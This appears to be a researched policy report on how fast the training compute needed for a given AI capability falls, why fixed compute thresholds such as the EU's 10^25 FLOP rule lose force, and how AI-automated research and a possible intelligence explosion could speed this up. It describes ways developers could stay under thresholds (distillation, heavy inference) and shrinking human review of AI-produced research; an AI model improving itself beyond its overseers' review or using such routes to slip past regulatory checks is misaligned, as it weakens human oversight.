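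Developers have also learned to divide compute better between model size and training text. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured bigger models, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), that correction alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

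Gundlach and colleagues trained a small Transformer repeatedly, changing one component each time, and measured how much compute it took to reach the same accuracy. Most changes cut that compute by less than half. The savings also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Combining the gains reported in published papers as if they were independent will therefore overstate the total.

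Better data may matter more than either, as the research group Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, it would have improved about a million-fold in that time, and the differences between the two models' designs don't come close to explaining a gain that large. But developers, who used to train on raw web pages, now filter their text heavily, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic data, which other models write for training. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

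Finally, developers improve models after pre-training. The largest recent gain came from training models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In early reasoning models, this raised scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as 10 times more training compute would have, but the models needed far more inference compute for each answer.

### Measuring the fall

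Researchers express all these improvements in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10^23 FLOP to match the performance an old one reached with 10^24, the gain is 10. Gains are hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training compute, and almost nobody trains a large model with outdated methods for comparison.

Ho and colleagues approached this with statistics. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Larger models and more data reduce the prediction error in a regular way:

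error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms act as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage every year, and calculated the percentages that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly 3-fold each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5-fold and 1.8-fold.

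That figure became the standard one, and other estimates came close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the standard figure covers only pre-training up to 2023, before reasoning models. It also rests on the plainly false assumption that all developers are equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI essay, written by someone who worked on the 2024 paper, calls Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal.

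Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method on newer models. Scher picked a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with the best data was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

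The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one line in Scher's results. The lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest covers less than seven months of 2025. Leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Much of the noise comes from developers who used an unusual amount of compute. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, although algorithms had not become several times better in that week.

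A critic in the discussion below Scher's post added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, or to have had the questions in their training data. Even so, the two made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the next year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall and the critic about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate is also 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

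Epoch AI's estimates are a little lower. Its *Capabilities index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, implies a gain of about 6-fold a year. The essay's best guess, which also counts post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. As one check, it compares two models that took about the same compute: GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, and the gap suggests a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

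### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates differ partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that a model already has. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better algorithms if their developers' compute stayed the same.

Catch-up progress should usually be faster than frontier progress. A follower knows that the result is possible, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher's figures concern only catch-up. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with today's compute. Ho and colleagues' 3-fold figure is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because it averages over models of all sizes and leaves out most of the techniques that help followers.

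The catch-up rate determines how soon a capability first reached above a training-run threshold can appear below it, while the frontier rate determines how much more the largest developers can do with the compute they already have.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured price rather than compute and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

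This is the cost of using a model, and much of the fall has nothing to do with training. Chips get cheaper, companies compete, and some of them sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Gundlach also worked on, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed only about 3-fold a year to algorithms. So the 13-fold figure shouldn't be used to calculate how fast the compute needed for training falls, though it matters to anyone who already has a trained model and only needs to run it.

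### What two years do to 10^25 FLOP

If the required compute starts at R and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is R ÷ r^t. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the EU's threshold. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that an H100 performs about 3.5×10^21 useful FLOP in a hundred days, so the original run needed about 2,900 chips.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Compute halves every | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | H100s for a hundred days, after two years |
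|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7.6 months | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 320 |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, index | 4.6 months | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 | 80 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 10^24 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 3.0 months | 6.3×10^23 | 3.9×10^22 | 11 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 2.0 months | 1.7×10^23 | 2.8×10^21 | 1 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because it implies that someone with one chip from 2022 could, in less than three months, match a run that had recently needed thousands of chips. Price data suggest that the fall in compute slows down. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If training compute follows a similar path, the highest rates apply to the first months after a capability appears, and projecting 60-fold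 a year over two years greatly overstates the fall.

Even the middle of the range for algorithmic progress is fast by the standards of the 1990s. Suppose that a capability needs 10^26 FLOP, and that a buyer can get 10^24 despite the controls and doubles that amount every year. Without better algorithms, the buyer would take 6.6 years to close the gap. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, the gap would close in 2.6 years. At 10-fold a year it would take 1.5 years, and at 60-fold just under one. In the 10-fold case, better algorithms account for more than three-quarters of the rate at which the gap closes.

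### Did past gains depend on scale?

These calculations assume the gain is the same at every size of training run, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the biggest improvements varied with the size of the run.

In one study, small LSTMs and Transformers were trained over a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute. Extending the two curves to 2023 budgets gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction, which also saves more as runs get larger, contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale contribute only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400 over 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same years. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account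 for 88 percent of the 3,400-fold gain.

At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. So developers with large budgets benefited most from the new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, partly because a researcher with a small budget may never notice that a method works well at scale.

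The extrapolation is a weak point. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less for the LSTMs, so the authors extended their curves at least ten-thousand-fold to reach 2023 budgets. They ran no experiments on data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit small runs. The paper also gives a formula for an extreme version of scale dependence, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If A rises to 100 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, because the formula uses the smaller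 of the two numbers. If T also rises to 100, capability is 10,000.

Scale dependence may protect a threshold at the frontier. For a fixed capability, the switch to Transformers brought a single reduction in the compute needed. Later models look increasingly efficient compared with LSTMs because they are larger, but their size does not reduce the compute that an older capability needs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of growing mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. If all progress were of this kind, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall in rare steps and stay constant in between.

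Scher's data point the other way. From 2023 to 2025, when nearly everyone already used Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the compute needed to reach a given score still fell about 10-fold a year or more for most scores. The likely causes are better data, post-training and learning from stronger models, none of which obviously requires a large budget.

### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers' budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many. They projected the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten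 of the largest took about 90 percent of the compute.

An April 2025 forecast put the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 at 103 to 306, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range was 45 to 148, with a median of 81. At the time, about 30 publicly known models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. To reach the medians, the first count would have to grow more than fivefold and the second about 40-fold in under four years.

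Their assumption about budgets has held up so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Each dollar also buys more compute every year, so the number of operations has probably grown faster than the spending.

The law will cover fewer models than the forecast counts. The EU does not regulate models that companies release only elsewhere, such as in China, and its rules for general-purpose AI may not apply to image and video generators. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. If the EU had to oversee 165 models, its 36-person evaluation unit would have more than four models per person.

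Whether it is a mistake to cover these extra models depends on what they can do, and better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would match one of about 2.4×10^27 FLOP in 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. Models that just cross the threshold in 2028 would then be far more capable than any that existed when it was set.

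A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP, less than 40 percent of the EU threshold, though the estimate probably leaves out post-training. The model scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, while GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, scored 21.5. The index exaggerates the difference because it includes tasks that nobody trained models for in 2023, but only a very large correction would make DeepSeek's model the weaker of the two.

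The Commission can correct only one of these errors at a time by changing the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would cover fewer models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it to 10^24 would catch models like DeepSeek's along with many that nobody is worried about.

Better algorithms help the largest developers as well as smaller ones. In a 2023 paper on compute efficiency, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects. Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given performance. Under the performance effect, every developer, including the largest, can train a better model on the same budget. A company that trains with a hundred times more compute than its rival can adopt the same new algorithm and stay ahead. New and dangerous capabilities should therefore still tend to appear first in the largest runs, which a threshold covers,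 and spread later to smaller ones.

This gives a government some warning but no protection from the capability once it has spread. The largest developers' lead also helps only against some dangers, such as software flaws that defenders can find before attackers do. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the existence of a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger.

### Distillation

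Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers, which are much more informative than ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, was a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train.

A threshold on training compute counts the compute used to train a student model but leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model it learned from. The EU's recital includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which covers running the teacher, but it does not mention the much larger amount used to train it. Epoch AI points out that many measurements of efficiency also leave out the teacher's training, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from compute that someone else used.

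Scher counts distilled models anyway, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. This is the right choice for judging a threshold, since a regulator should care about what a small developer can produce, whatever help it had. It would be misleading for judging how fast science advances.

Distillation can reproduce an existing capability in a model trained with less compute than the threshold, but it doesn't let the student model surpass its teacher. Someone has to train the teacher first, usually in a run that the law covers. Whether the capability then spreads depends partly on how freely the teacher's developer lets others collect its answers. A threshold could therefore still be useful if it made the developers of teacher models responsible for preventing large-scale copying.

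### Inference scaling

A developer can also get more from a modest model by using more compute each time it answers, either to let it reason for longer or to produce many attempts and pick the best one. A count of training compute doesn't include this extra compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in a model that compensates with heavy inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the 100-fold reduction they imply is much larger than the roughly 10-fold gain of the early reasoning models.

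Alibaba's Qwen models show, on a smaller scale, how a newer model can need less training compute but cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute, a rate equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. It did better on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering, and about as well when it didn't. But with reasoning it cost more to use, because the price per word was similar and it wrote many more words.

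The size of this loophole depends on the cost of the task. Scher thinks inference costs matter little for catastrophic misuse, and cites a paper in which models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A group that wants one successful attack can easily pay a hundred times that. Scher's critic replied that inference costs enough to matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Both can be right, because the price of a given result falls so quickly that an attack too expensive this year may be affordable the next.

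Large-scale inference needs many chips, so chip controls still affect it even though training-run thresholds do not. A single user needs little compute, and that amount is shrinking. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

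The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's account, Hooker argues that thresholds are shortsighted because they rely on a stable relation between training compute and capability, when the evidence shows the relation is neither stable nor steadily rising. She also argues that thresholds don't account for how people use a model after training. Hooker expected that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

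In a reply the same year, Heim and Koessler argued that Hooker had raised real problems but misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They think thresholds should show regulators where large risks might arise and make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. Evaluations of a model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. If a law requires precautions for every model above the threshold, developers should be able to drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Better measures of risk exist, including evaluations and estimates of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), but they are harder to obtain, and some are not available until the model exists.

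Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and described algorithmic progress as a slow improvement in techniques rather than a way to evade the law. That description was fair for progress of 3-fold a year. If progress is 10-fold a year, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP needs 10^24 a year later, and the EU has already spent more than a year discussing whether to change its threshold. Developers can also use distillation and heavy inference deliberately to stay below a threshold. Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists heavy inference among four such methods, along with fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of one, and expanding one.

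The two sides disagree less than it seems about the largest models. Hooker objects that compute is a crude measure of risk, but this matters little if exceeding the threshold only leads to a closer look. If the model is harmless, its developer has to run some tests, and these correct the mistake. There is no such correction for a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody tests unless the law provides another way to find it, as EU law does by letting the Commission designate models itself.

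Heim and Koessler are persuasive about new capabilities, which will probably continue to come from the largest training runs. Hooker's criticism is much stronger for capabilities that are a year or two old, since by then smaller runs can reproduce them and a compute threshold no longer identifies who has them. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold may need to change, but do not think the direction is obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators would have reason to raise it if they learn that models above it are fairly safe, or if it starts to burden companies with few resources.

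## How automated research changes the rate of efficiency gains

Human researchers did nearly all the work behind the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2025. AI systems have since taken over part of that work, so those rates may understate how fast the required compute will fall from now on. The size of the gap depends on how much AI speeds up research and on whether each efficiency gain makes the next one come sooner.

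### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). In about 90 percent of the work, Claude did at least large pieces under close human direction, but it did none of the work fully on its own. About 30,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools, were doing research and engineering for the company.

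Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, so the 26 percent is best treated as a rough estimate. The rise over six months is probably more reliable than the figure itself, if the rating method stayed the same.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to count. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems by May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Infobae reported that the company's securities filing put the share above 90 percent in September. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent for new code at Google.

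Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, even instant code can at most double their output.

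Research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, is harder to automate. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In another experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, Claude scored 97 percent and two human researchers scored 23 percent with a similar amount of time. That problem had a numerical score, which many research questions lack.

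### Savings that somebody has measured

Anthropic has long asked its models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the models now do far better than people given the same amount of time. BeInCrypto reports that, in a code speed-up test, Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up and skilled humans a 4-fold one.

A 52-fold gain is unlikely in a frontier training run, because engineers have already removed most of the waste from such runs. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose and test programs, gives a better idea of the gains still available. It made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These savings are worth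 a lot of money at Google's scale, but a developer would need about 70 improvements of 1 percent to halve its training time.

Faster code gets more useful operations per second out of the same chips, so it raises the uncontrollable level. Better training methods can also help a developer stay under a threshold in total FLOP, but faster code doesn't if the run still takes the same number of operations.

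Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the operations in training, so a better method could lower the total. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^3 for the schoolbook method and about n^2.37 for the best method known before 2026.

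The result probably saves no compute in practice. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, but it leaves out the constant factor. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^3 is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so the new method uses fewer operations only if its constant is less than about 1,000 times that of the schoolbook method. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have constants so large that nobody uses them. Chip designers also build AI chips to run the schoolbook method on small blocks, which keeps rounding errors low and data close to the processor. If someone found a version with a small constant that suited these chips, training runs could need far fewer operations, and every threshold in total FLOP would need rewriting.

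### How much faster Anthropic's progress has become

Individual savings don't show how much faster the whole process has become. The best evidence on that is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models.

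METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to a summary by Globaia, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

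The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that might help its rivals move faster. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August. METR's figures included unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference.

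Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithmic efficiency would have to grow for AI progress to double in speed. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each used to grow 4-fold a year, their product grew 16-fold. At twice the speed, the product would grow 256-fold (16 × 16) a year. If training compute still grows 4-fold, efficiency has to grow 64-fold (4 × 4 × 4), which is three times its old speed. Cotra puts the real figure at two to three times.

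That is a large change for a compute threshold, because an efficiency gain of 3-fold a year becomes 9-fold at twice the speed and 27-fold at three times the speed. At first, the faster gains apply only to Anthropic. Other developers need less compute once they learn of a new training method, and the redactions suggest that Anthropic wants to delay their learning of its methods.

### A model of the feedback loop

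Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances. Let S be algorithmic efficiency and E the research effort going into it. In each short period, S rises by an amount proportional to S^(1−b) × E^a. Dividing by S gives its growth rate:

growth rate of S = E^a ÷ S^b

The exponent a measures how much more progress comes from more effort. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

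As long as humans do the research, research effort, E, grows as fast as companies hire people and buy chips for experiments. The growth rate of efficiency, S, then settles at a ÷ b times the growth rate of effort, because at that rate E^a and S^b grow equally fast. If a ÷ b is 1.2 and effort grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency grows about 3-fold a year.

The situation changes when AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for E in the formula gives:

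growth rate of S = S^(a−b)

If a is greater than b, each efficiency gain makes the next one come faster, even if the company buys no more chips. If a equals b, progress continues at a constant rate. If a is smaller than b, progress slows but never stops.

The table shows how long a 1,000-fold efficiency gain (about ten doublings) would take if efficiency initially grows 3-fold a year. It sets b to 1 for simplicity and holds the number of chips fixed.

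| Ratio a ÷ b | Each doubling takes | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52 percent longer than the last | 77 years |
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 13 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 13 percent less time | 3.7 years |
| 3.6 | 84 percent less time | 9 months |

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the ratio and judged from past improvements in AI software that the feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The first and last rows of the table show the two ends of that range, so the estimates barely narrow down what would happen. The estimates also come from years in which humans did the research, and nobody knows whether ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AI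 researchers.

### Can researchers replace chips?

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of those researchers may have nothing useful to do. This is the main objection to the idea that AI progress could take off without more hardware.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on research effort. The next table gives the research effort from multiplying the number of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

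| Researchers | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never more than double, and the feedback loop soon fades. At 1, the loop continues but is weaker. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. When chips are fixed, only labour grows with efficiency, so progress accelerates only if 0.55 × a exceeds b, which means a ÷ b must be above 1.8 rather than 1. A ratio of 1.2 would fall well short if it came from years in which researchers and chips grew together.

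Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic version counts all research compute and gives an elasticity of about 2.6, so researchers can replace chips fairly easily. Another version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of the latest models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips.

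The two results differ because training runs have grown so fast. A company's compute may rise tenfold, but if the largest models also need ten times as much, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data can't settle this, because they cover only four companies and the authors had to estimate much of the input.

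Those who expect rapid progress reply that AI researchers could choose experiments better, stop failing ones sooner and learn more from each result. Better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs if its purpose is to reach a given level of performance. Eth and Davidson thought there were plausible ways around the compute demands of experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains grew with scale, which counts against relying on small experiments.

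Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that evidence from Anthropic weakens the most extreme view, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while growth in its training compute did not speed up. Davidson adds that this does not bear on the more moderate views he finds more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

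Cotra calculates that if labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling or tripling the speed of efficiency gains takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. If these figures are right, a tenfold increase in effective labour has only doubled the overall pace, so compute is already limiting progress, though it hasn't stopped it.

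Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration than METR estimates. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. This argument assumes that Anthropic did give researchers more chips, which is reasonable because its spending on compute has grown several-fold a year. Regular figures on how Anthropic divides its compute, the third of its new measures, would help to test that assumption.

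If Tadepalli is right, the recent speed-up is weaker evidence that AI researchers can do without more chips. Davidson largely accepts METR's attribution but writes that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself ever faster) is "far from inevitable".

### How soon a threshold would fail

Even a steady increase in speed matters for a compute threshold. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, that a buyer can get 10^24 FLOP despite export controls, and that better hardware raises the buyer's compute 1.4-fold a year. The formula for the closing time (the years until the two levels meet) then gives these results.

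| Efficiency gain a year | Roughly equivalent to | Closing time | Share of the closing due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 4.8 years | 77 percent |
| 10-fold | The same progress at twice the speed | 2.6 years | 87 percent |
| 30-fold | The same progress at three times the speed | 1.8 years | 91 percent |

Stopping all growth in the buyer's hardware would add a year and a half to the closing time in the slowest case, but only about two months in the fastest. The closing time would be shorter if the buyer also spent more each year or smuggled more chips.

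These figures assume constant rates, which automated research may change. If efficiency gains start at 3-fold a year and their speed doubles every year, the gap closes in 2.6 years, the same time as with a constant 10-fold annual gain. A government that measured the rate in the first year and assumed it would stay constant would expect the gap to take 4.8 years to close.

The table also assumes that the buyer learns of every new method at once. If methods take a year to spread, the gap stays open about ten months longer if efficiency improves 10-fold a year, and eleven months longer if it improves 30-fold. At these speeds, a government benefits more from secrecy about training methods than from stopping the growth of the buyer's hardware. Distillation weakens the effect of secrecy, since a buyer who can train on a leading model's answers may not need to know its developer's methods.

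### What could slow the process

Efficiency can't improve forever. If only a further 100-fold gain is possible in the example, hardware has to close the remaining tenfold gap, which takes 6.8 years if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, however fast AI does research. Nobody knows where the limit is, but the human brain provides some evidence. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match what the brain does. At that speed, 30 years of life come to about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in California and New York. This figure leaves out how evolution prepared the brain for learning, so it doesn't prove that anyone could train an expert AI system with so little compute. But it gives little reason to hope that a limit on efficiency will keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP effective.

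Data could run short sooner. Better training data was probably the largest source of recent gains, and AI can produce more of it most easily where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. IFP warns that progress on such tasks may not carry over to work with no clear right answer. METR's doubling also concerns well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress elsewhere. These limits offer little reassurance about a threshold meant to prevent cyberattacks, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked.

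Testing takes time as well. If every new generation of models needs a training run of a hundred days, there can be at most three or four generations a year, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. Eth and Davidson considered this limit and thought developers could partly avoid it, for example by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. People also need time to review what AI researchers produce, and Chan and colleagues point out that faster research increases the number of experiments and decisions that need review. A company under competitive pressure could review less.

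Shortages of chips and energy could also slow progress. Anthropic includes this among its three scenarios, along with the possibility that the curves flatten on their own, but considers such a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

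### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for the full automation of AI research differ by more than a decade. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028. In a simple model by METR, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029.

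The latest evidence has led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Cotra reaches a similar result for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds, and also calls the extrapolation naive. One measurement of a doubling at one company can't show whether the next doubling will be faster or slower.

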